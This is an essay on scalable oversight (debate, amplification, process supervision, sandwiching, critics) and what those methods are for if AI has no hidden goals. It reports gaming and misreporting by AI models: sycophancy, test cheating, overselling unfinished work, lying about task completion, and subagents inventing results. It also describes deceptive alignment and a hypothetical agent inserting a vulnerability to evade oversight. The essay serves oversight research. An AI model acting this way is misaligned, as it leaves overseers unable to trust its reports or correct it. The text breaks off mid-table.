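# Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong research if AI systems have no hidden goals

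## What it means to rule out hidden goals

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that develops methods to help a supervisor, either a person or a weaker AI model, judge work that is too hard, long or expensive to judge unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the overseer must work with substantially fewer resources than the system under review, and that the method must stay reliable even where the overseer could not reproduce the system's reasoning.

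*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes legal contracts. If a contract runs to several thousand pages, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to establish that it does what the clients wanted. Somebody still has to accept or reject it, and also score it if the developer wants to train the model on the result. Shah and colleagues propose a second model that looks for flaws and points to a few suspect lines, which a lawyer can then check quickly.

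Researchers usually defend such methods as protection against capable models with hidden goals, meaning aims that a model knowingly pursues against its developers' wishes while concealing them. Such a model might bury a clause that served its own ends on page 2,000 of a contract. But the contract would be just as long if the model had no ends of its own. If we assume that no model has hidden goals, the remaining reasons for the research depend on what that assumption excludes, and "misaligned AI ruled out" can mean two quite different things.

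### The four methods

Each method involves a judge, the person or model that decides whether to accept or reward an answer. To test whether a method works, researchers usually need ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the judge. They keep it from the judge during the experiment, then count how often the judge arrived at it. In real use, as with the contract, nobody has the ground truth.

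In debate, models argue for and against an answer before a judge. Researchers hope that a judge who would never have found a subtle flaw alone can recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones. Models answer these, and a supervisor combines their answers. The supervisor never has to answer the hard question as a whole, but somebody must split it sensibly and combine the answers correctly.

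Process supervision grades each step of a solution instead of only its final result, so a judge can reject a solution that reaches the right number by an invalid step.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. Researchers who pursue it accept that the labels contain errors and look for training methods that lead the strong model to learn the task without reproducing the errors.

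Debate, amplification and process supervision all try to give the judge a better basis for a verdict. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the judge as fallible as before, so Shah and colleagues treat it as a way to avoid having to improve human oversight.

### DeepMind's four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues divide the risks of advanced AI into four areas, mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defences against a malicious person differ from those against a malicious machine.

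- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs a system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A hacker might get help with an attack on critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give confident answers that withstand human scrutiny although it knows them to be wrong.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs without knowing that it will. An AI agent in charge of a power grid might overload a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
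- Structural risks: many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and harm results that no change to a single one of them would have prevented.

The areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not cover everything.

The word "knowingly" is important here, and the DeepMind researchers use it in an unusually wide sense. They count an output as misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. If a system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told the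 system about the funeral, the joke counts as a mistake rather than misalignment.

DeepMind's broad definition of misalignment includes behaviour that few people would describe as scheming. One of the examples is a loan-decision system that disproportionately rejects applicants from minority groups because some part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's group. This model is misaligned under the definition, even though it doesn't plan or conceal anything. Ruling out misalignment in this sense therefore means ruling out much more than hidden goals.

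Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources. Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a flawed reward or instruction without doing what the designers wanted. Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data and leads to unwanted behaviour only in new situations. Neither requires concealment. Concealment occurs in what they call deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-horizon goal that it knows its developers do not want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They say deceptive alignment requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and the ability to plan. They consider specification gaming very common and expect models to become able to plan as they improve. They are least certain that goal misgeneralization will produce long-horizon goals, which they had not observed when they wrote.

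Hidden goals are thus the last step in a sequence that begins with an ordinary problem, a slightly wrong reward. Ruling them out could mean assuming away only that last step, or the wrong reward as well.

### The narrow and the strict assumption

Under the narrow assumption, no model has hidden goals, but training can still teach a model to exploit flaws in its feedback. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make almost the same assumption in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They examine what could go wrong if AI agents did safety research without scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. They note that a model that doesn't scheme may still engage in reward hacking, which is specification gaming directed at a training reward or a test.

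The strict assumption adds that no model has hidden goals or exploits flawed feedback, so only honest mistakes and human misuse remain. This is much harder to believe, because it requires either perfect feedback or models that do not respond to its flaws. The strict assumption is still useful, because any reason for oversight research that holds under it does not depend on a view about what training does to a model's aims. Reasons that hold only under the narrow assumption depend on developers continuing to train with imperfect feedback.

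| Failure | Narrow assumption | Strict assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals | Gone | Gone |
| Specification gaming | Remains | Gone |
| Goal misgeneralization without concealment | Remains | Gone |
| Mistakes | Remain | Remain |
| Misuse | Remains | Remains |
| Structural risks | Untouched | Untouched |

Goal misgeneralization needs the qualification because the wrong goal can be either hidden or open. The narrow assumption rules out only hidden goals, so a model could still openly pursue the wrong one. Structural risks are outside the comparison because they do not depend on a fault in any one system, and a method for judging single answers does little to address them.

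Both assumptions are meant to isolate a reason for research, and neither is meant to describe the systems of 2026. An earlier essay, *low stakes alignment*, takes a similar approach. It considers only low-stakes decisions in order to separate the search for a good training objective from the problem of making sure that models robustly pursue it.

### Four cases

Flattery is the easiest case to classify. When a developer trains a chatbot towards high user ratings, and users rate answers a little higher for agreeing with them, the model learns to agree. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned liking or disliking it. The model's evaluation agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. They suggest that some part of the model infers the user's sentiment and that this inference influences the evaluation. This is specification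 gaming and involves no hidden goal, so under the narrow assumption the developer still needs a judge who can tell an accurate answer from a pleasing one, while the strict assumption excludes such flattery by stipulation.

Code that passes weak tests is harder to classify, because DeepMind's version of the story contains two failures. Human programmers review a system's code, and the developers reward the system according to how many of its changes go into use. It learns to write efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Later, with more permissions and less oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that allows it to deploy code without any oversight. Shah and colleagues present the whole story as an illustration of deceptive alignment. The narrow assumption rules out the vulnerability, which requires a hidden goal,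 but not the weak tests, which require only a reward that counted deployed changes when the developers wanted correct ones.

In practice the line is less clean, since a habit of cutting corners where nobody looks already resembles concealment. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes such behaviour mainly in two of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on unusually difficult tasks. The models frequently oversold unfinished work, and on very hard tasks they quite commonly cheated without making it clear. When the author asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted immediately that they had not. That can count as honesty, or as a sign that the relevant knowledge had been available to the model all along. The author blames poor training incentives and a jumble of learned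 heuristics, and does not think the behaviour reflects coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. On that interpretation, the behaviour is a form of specification gaming and is compatible with the narrow assumption. Anyone who finds the interpretation too generous will have to attribute some of the behaviour to hidden goals, and will find the narrow assumption harder to grant.

Later models still behave this way. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme setting, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday work.

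Under both assumptions, a model can still produce a false proof that it believes, which on its face involves no gaming. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors that frontier models already make. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when under no direct pressure to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its responses to related questions. A lie is a statement that the model believes is false and intends others to accept, while inaccuracy is a mismatch between belief and ground truth. By these definitions the false proof is honest but inaccurate, and a judge who asked the model whether every step was valid would get a sincere but useless yes.

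The strict assumption allows a model to believe its own bad proofs only if flawed rewards did not cause the belief. Shah and colleagues imagine a stock-trading system that earned rewards for profitable trades and received penalties only when someone caught it insider trading. Training could then select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. Similarly, graders who reward proofs for looking right could produce a model that believes its own bad proofs. The strict assumption rules out that model, but not one that believes a bad proof because it isn't good enough at mathematics.

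The new compound is purely a mistake. Someone asks a system to design a material, and the result has destructive properties that nobody foresaw, including the system. This can happen under both assumptions, and it shows a limit of oversight. An overseer who learned everything the system knew would still not learn of the danger, because the harm comes from chemical properties the system did not know about. *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, a 2022 forum post by johnswentworth, states this limit in its title. Questions from a judge might still help with a danger that the model had not considered but could work out if asked. For dangers beyond the knowledge of everyone involved, Shah and colleagues, who leave mistakes out of the scope of their plan, point to other safeguards, such as deployment in stages and automatic checks on an action before it takes effect.

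### Why DeepMind aims oversight at specification gaming

Amplified oversight is DeepMind's name for what most of the literature calls scalable oversight. It rests on a principle that Shah and colleagues call informed oversight: misalignment would be impossible if the overseers knew everything that the system "knew" when it produced an output, and always endorsed outputs correctly. Achieving this for every output in every situation is very ambitious. Amplified oversight aims to achieve it for one input and one output at a time. The goal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the system's reasons for that output and had unlimited time to reflect on the right decision.

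Feedback of that quality bears directly on specification gaming because a model can learn to exploit any systematic error in its ratings. In the common training method, people compare or rate a model's answers, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Length is a well-known example. Raters may reward informative answers, which tend to be long, or they may get tired and assume that longer is better. The reward model picks up the association, and the trained model learns to write long answers whether or not they contain more information. This happens without the raters, the developers or either model hiding anything. A judge who could see that the extra paragraphs added nothing would not reward them, which would remove the incentive.

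The same approach does not work for goal misgeneralization. Its failures appear in situations that differ from those in training, so even a perfect score on every training example would not be enough to prevent them. Shah and colleagues instead rely on what they call robust training, which exposes the model to a wider range of situations before release.

Another objection to amplified oversight also doesn't depend on deceit. The method reduces a question that is too hard for people to questions they can supposedly handle, but people can be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions. Shah and colleagues concede this and suggest that developers might model such biases and correct for them, an approach they call ambitious.

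Without hidden goals, an overseer would find it easier to learn what a system knows, which is one half of the principle of informed oversight. Suppose a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects and the overseer asks what the main ones are. Shah and colleagues distinguish an honest answer from a dishonest one, in which the system decides to hide them. A system without hidden goals would not strategically conceal the side effects, although under the narrow assumption a learned habit of telling people what they like to hear could still affect its answer. The other half of the principle, that the overseer must endorse outputs correctly, would be no easier to satisfy. For example, a lawyer with a candid model and a contract of several thousand pages would still have to decide whether to sign it.

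## Why work that cannot be checked is a problem even for an honest model

A developer might train the next model on the lawyer's decision about the contract, so a wrong verdict could do damage well beyond that one document. The argument that work nobody can fully check is a problem even with an honest model has four premises:

1. Models do work that their judges cannot fully verify.
2. Training a model on a judge's verdicts, or using them to choose among its answers, favours whatever the judge accepts.
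3. This happens without any hidden goal.
4. Better verdicts therefore lead to better work.

### The price of a verdict

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced scalable oversight as the problem of a designer who knows the right objective, or could find out by asking someone, but lacks the resources to ask very often. The paper sorted machine learning accidents by what had gone wrong in the design. It distinguished scalable oversight from cases where the designer writes down the wrong objective, and from cases where the objective is right but the system learns from too little data or bad data.

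Amodei and colleagues give the example of a fictional robot that cleans an office. It should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a phone that somebody may have lost. It can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything, so the rest of the time it has to extrapolate from earlier answers. The robot is no cleverer than the office staff and has no hidden plan. Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could discuss accidents such as throwing away the phone productively without invoking superintelligent systems.

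Later definitions focus more on systems that outperform their overseers, but much of the problem is still the time it takes to check the work. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a large code base, runs some tests and submits the change. An engineer who spent a week on it could probably work out what the change does, whether the tests cover it and whether it creates a security hole. But if the agent submits fifty changes a day, the engineer may have ten minutes for each.

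Oversight is then a matter of degree. The developer in effect sets a review budget for each action, and that budget determines how subtle an error must be to go unnoticed. A better method lets a reviewer catch subtler errors in the same ten minutes, or the same errors in five. Speed can matter as well as cost, since an agent that needs approval before it runs a command has to wait for the reviewer. If larger models learn from fewer examples, developers might also spend more per action and buy a small number of very expensive reviews.

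Shah and colleagues expect human oversight to remain too expensive to apply to every action, even if researchers find reliable ways to judge individual actions. They think judging a limited number of actions will probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures. Developers increasingly delegate the judging to a cheaper AI model, which can examine far more cases. This model is less accurate, however, and usually weaker than the system it oversees.

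Giving evaluators more time does not always help. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes mistakes caused by haste or inattention as tractable, but the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and extended time. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that models can do harder tasks as AI progresses, but people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks. He expects training on human feedback to start failing roughly where tasks become too hard for people to evaluate.

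### What a judge's approval is worth

A fallible judge can still be useful, and a short calculation shows how useful. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 57 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. If an oversight method cuts the share of wrong answers accepted from 30% to 20%, the judge accepts 8 wrong ones, and 88% of the accepted answers are right.

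The gain of five percentage points comes from removing a third of the accepted errors. It is larger on harder work. If only 20% of the answers are right, the same improvement in the judge raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 44% to 54%, so an accepted answer becomes more likely to be right than wrong.

The calculation is the same whatever goals the model has. The remaining wrong answers are the ones this judge failed to recognise, so showing them to the same judge again is unlikely to help much. The calculation treats *b* as fixed, but *b* can rise if the model learns from the verdicts.

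### How training can mislead the judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured such a rise with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. The researchers trained two small models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers had ground truth for both tasks, which for programming was an average of 34 tests per problem.

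Thirty-five hired judges had three minutes to assess each answer. Another 10, all computing or electronics students, had ten minutes to assess each program and could run it on their own test cases. The judges saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the judges, who had relied on two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

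| Training | Change in judges' approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. If the judge who accepted 30% of wrong answers instead accepted 48%, an increase about as large as the one in the programming experiment, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 83% to 75%. But the judge would accept 76% of all answers instead of 69%, so a developer who tracked approval would think the model had improved.

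The judges spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer layout made the error easy to find. On the reading questions, when the trained model argued for a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often than the untrained model did.

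Wen and colleagues use "mislead" for an effect that the developers did not intend, and their experiment doesn't show that the models had goals of their own. They also tested a type of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on the newly trained programming model. This suggests that developers can't rely on tools built to catch planted misbehaviour to make up for a poor judge, though it doesn't prove that the model had no internal sign of its errors.

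In the most informative comparison, the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness. Correctness rose, and the judges' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the flawed reward. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than training as such, caused most of the problem. It is also fairly direct evidence that better verdicts produce better work, although no method of oversight can guarantee verdicts as accurate as ground truth.

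The models were tiny by current standards, and judges given an afternoon for each answer would presumably have caught more errors. But a similar problem reached ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had probably weakened another reward signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with a small number of users had looked favourable, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis and not a controlled experiment, but it fits the pattern, since the users who judged the answers liked them.

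### Choosing answers and training on them

All of these problems remain under the narrow assumption. The strict assumption rules out the effect that Wen and colleagues measured, because it stipulates that no model exploits flawed feedback, but it doesn't rule out bad selection. If a developer draws several answers from a finished model and keeps the ones that the judge accepts, any errors in them will be errors the judge could not see. This can happen without any change to the model, because the developer chooses the answers. Drawing more answers can make the problem worse. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring of a thousand attempts, there are many more chances for an answer to score highest because of an error the judge can't see.

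In training, unlike selection, the verdicts change the model that produces the next answer. Accepted answers become more likely, including the wrong ones. If the model learns to exploit a consistent bias, such as the preference for length, *b* goes up. The strict assumption excludes such exploitation, but the model still learns less than it would from accurate verdicts, because accepting a wrong answer leaves the error uncorrected and rejecting a right one discourages a good method.

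Training like this is easiest to imagine if the judge's errors are random, because a model cannot exploit errors that have no pattern, but real judges' errors usually have patterns. Anyone who grants the strict assumption must therefore base the argument mainly on selection and on the model's honest mistakes.

### Research that only experts could reject

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found something close to good-faith failure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had worked on the questions for months, then graded the results as conference reviewers.

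They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, abandoned them too quickly and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

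Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents generally dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the coordinating agent caught all five before the final draft. Some collaborators, though, thought that settling so early on a negative result resembled reward hacking. If they are right, the case belongs under the narrow assumption. Otherwise, it shows that an agent can report its experiments honestly and still produce unreliable research.

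A less expert judge might have accepted the papers. One automated reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight. Other tools were harsher, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The experiment therefore gives some information about *b* in the earlier formula and none about *a*.

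Ordinary peer review isn't a very demanding standard. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

The study is weak evidence about what AI agents can do in general. Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. The team also discloses that some of its core members were already known to doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did produce similar failures. The study still gives a good idea of how much work a reliable verdict takes. Each one took days from someone who already knew the exact question, so the team could study only two papers. No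 developer could get such reviews for everything that thousands of agents produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on extending human oversight to such large volumes of code and experiments.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examines the same difficulty in an essay on automating alignment research. He asks why developers might fail to get good research from models that are capable of it and do not scheme. The models might cheat the evaluation or tell the evaluators what they want to hear. The evaluators might also be clueless, meaning they do not know what to think of an output. Cluelessness remains a problem under the strict assumption because the model's behaviour does not cause it.

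People seldom judge research by the output alone. Carlsmith notes that a researcher often has good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work, while such evidence about an AI may be harder to get. Assuming that the model has no hidden goals replaces some of this evidence, and the strict assumption replaces more. A model could meet either assumption and still be incompetent, so the evaluator still has to examine the work.

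How hard it is to evaluate work depends on the field. Carlsmith thinks evaluation is easiest where success means improving a clear number. Empirical science is harder to evaluate, but evaluators can use experiments and predictions to check it, and people have a good record of doing so. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for AI safety, where people can think and argue about an answer but may never see whether it was right.

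Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies facing the same problem when they try to automate AI development, product design or business strategy, because this means it should attract a great deal of effort. But he warns that solutions could arrive too late for safety research, and he doubts that AI assistance can always make people able to evaluate work that is beyond them. For example, he thinks a large team of average online workers would struggle to evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. He does consider work at the level of the best human experts substantially easier to evaluate than superhuman work.

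### Why safety researchers want better feedback

Better work is not necessarily safer work, so the effect of flawed feedback matters. Flawed feedback might give a model hidden goals, which both assumptions exclude. It might push the model towards outputs that are catastrophic in themselves, or it might only make the model less useful than it could have been.

Some safety researchers consider the loss of usefulness the most important of these. They doubt that a model would cause a catastrophe by exploiting a flawed reward unless earlier models had already done smaller, visible damage in the same way, which would have warned developers. Others agree that such exploitation would be unlikely to come as a surprise, but still worry about it, and they think flawed rewards could have a large effect on whether models learn to scheme. If models have no hidden goals, much of this disagreement disappears,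 and on either view the main reason that uncheckable work is a problem is that it makes models less useful, including for safety research.

### Testing whether help improves the verdict

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test oversight methods on tasks where the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, or train it to give them, without help from experts, who only grade the outcome at the end.

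Cotra gives the example of a group of people without medical training who try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice. They are not allowed to consult a clinician or the medical literature. Their position is similar to that of anyone supervising a model that knows more than they do, except that someone can tell them afterwards how well they did.

Anthropic ran a simplified version in 2022. It used answer keys instead of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not train it. They answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exams in many subjects, and from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. For QuALITY they had five minutes per question, far too little time to read the story, which was about 5,000 words long.

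| Who answered | Correct on MMLU | Correct on QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Just by talking with the model, people did better than either they or the model did alone. They asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. On MMLU, they often asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation so they could spot inconsistencies. The model was unreliable rather than hostile, but participants still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible. When their combined vote on an MMLU question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

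The study was small, with five people and 100 questions per condition for each task. Anthropic excluded the best participant from each group because these two had scored 84% and 89% without help, and so knew too much, or read too fast, for the design to work. The others saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which strategies worked, but a real overseer would not have those answers.

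Nobody trained a model on the participants' answers either, so the experiment shows that assistance can improve verdicts but not that better verdicts lead to better work. Wen and colleagues tested that step, but with ground truth as the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

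## Critiques and debate when nobody is trying to deceive

In Anthropic's experiment, participants had to work out for themselves where the model might have gone wrong. A critic does part of that work. It is a second model, which can be a copy of the first, that reads the first model's answer and writes down any faults it finds. The judge reads the answer and the critique before deciding. If the reported fault is that a program crashes on an empty list, the judge can run the program on one to check.

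In 2024 OpenAI trained a critic model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code that other models had written. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that in earlier work such critiques helped people find flaws in code and summaries, but that critics also invented problems. A reviewer who accepted every objection would therefore reject some good code. The paper also cites a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise, so developers can't assume that critics will keep up with the models they review.

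In a debate, a model can reply to criticism of its answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models give different answers to a question, then take turns making a limited number of short statements, in which they can attack each other's claims. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one model's gain in reward is the other's loss, and the models learn by playing against copies of themselves.

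### Following one line of argument

Irving and colleagues argue that a judge with little time can settle much harder questions by following a single line of argument than by examining a whole answer. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. If the question is how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion), the judge can test whether any one number is prime but can't test them all.

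One debater claims a total for a range of a billion numbers. The opponent asks for separate totals for the lower and upper halves. The judge checks that these add up to the claimed total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. The opponent picks that half, and the first debater splits it again. After 30 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests, so the judge can settle the original question with about 30 additions and one test.

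The general result comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can solve the problems in the class P without help. If one model supplies an answer and evidence for it, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. A debate of polynomially many rounds lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

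The theorem assumes optimal play. In the prime example, this means the opponent must know at every split which half contains the mistake. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error, but a person judging an argument about a contract is less reliable than a test for prime numbers.

### What the opponent is for

If no model is trying to deceive, the opponent in the prime example still serves to find errors. The first debater might have a bug in its counting program and report a wrong total in good faith. The opponent would lead the judge to the place where the count goes wrong, just as it would if the first debater were lying.

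Much of the dishonesty in debate experiments comes from the researchers, who assign one debater a wrong answer and instruct it to win. They usually assign answers in consultancy too, the comparison case in which one model argues unopposed, and the consultant has to defend the wrong answer about half the time. This is a reasonable way to imitate an adviser who may be lying, but a model without hidden goals would normally argue for the answer it believed.

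Current models don't always argue an assigned position well. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback often refused to argue for incorrect positions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) required its debaters to keep to an assigned position, because otherwise the two might have drifted towards the same position in different words.

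Assigned advocacy isn't deception in the ordinary sense because the judge knows the debaters were assigned their sides, just as a court knows a defence lawyer's role. But the judge still hears a skilled argument for a false answer, which a sincere adviser would make only by mistake. Experiments with assigned sides therefore tend to overstate the danger of listening to a single honest model.

### Arguments that nobody can fault

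Honest debaters can still fall short of optimal play. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described trials from around 2020 with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to stop particular tricks, such as using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning later, but they could not fix one problem. A dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

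In the example about prime numbers, the opponent might know from some other method that the total is too high without knowing which half contains the error. If it guesses the wrong half, the debate ends at a number the first debater is right about, and the judge gives the win to the wrong side.

Debaters cannot always write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that a person could judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version that an AI system could judge is short. Debaters therefore have to split the problem into parts and explore only one path through them, and the result depends on somebody knowing which path to take. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the difficulty as unequal effort, because the dishonest side can use an easy strategy that leaves its opponent with a much harder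 problem. Researchers have since proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the second debater estimates how likely each part is to be correct and no longer has to name the faulty one.

Honest confusion can produce the same kind of argument. Suppose a model writes a proof with 1,000 steps, and each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right. The whole proof then has only about a 37% chance of being right. If the judge asks about any particular step, the model can sincerely answer that it is almost certainly correct, and a critic with the same knowledge will agree, even though the proof as a whole is probably wrong.

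Honesty does help, because an honest debater makes hard-to-find errors only by accident, whereas one that wants to win will make them on purpose. An honest critic can also tell the judge that it believes the conclusion is false but cannot find the fault, so the judge knows to withhold approval, though not what to correct. This advantage shrinks under the narrow assumption, since training on a judge's verdicts will favour arguments whose errors neither the critic nor the judge can locate, even if no model is trying to hide them.

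### Hidden and visible evidence

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate improves verdicts. In 2022, two studies by Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Anthropic also used. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate did help on the same test. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts their explanation for the difference. The later debates ran for as long as the judge wanted, and the judge could ask questions but could not read the story, whereas judges in the earlier studies had a short time to read it.

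That last difference also separates two studies from 2024, as Elasky and colleagues describe them. Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models helped judges who could not see the passage. Kenton and colleagues tested tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where a weaker model could see everything it needed, and found weak effects or none. If the judge can't see the evidence, an opponent can help simply by quoting a sentence that the other side left out, but otherwise it has to help the judge reason about the evidence.

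Supervisors of honest models will meet both situations. A lawyer with a contract too long to read is in much the same position as a judge who cannot see the story, so an opponent can help by finding the relevant clause. A mathematician checking a two-page proof can see every line but may still miss a false one.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the evidence is visible and no model is assigned a false answer to defend. A proposer generated its own answer to a problem and argued for it, a critic decided for itself whether to agree, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer still chose its own answer but there was no critic. Both conditions come close to the strict assumption, since nobody instructed or trained a model to mislead the judge.

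The tasks, all of which have ground truth, were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so approving everything earns a poor score. They also read samples of the judges' responses to see how often a judge had checked the claims itself before reaching a correct verdict.

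| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked the claims, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
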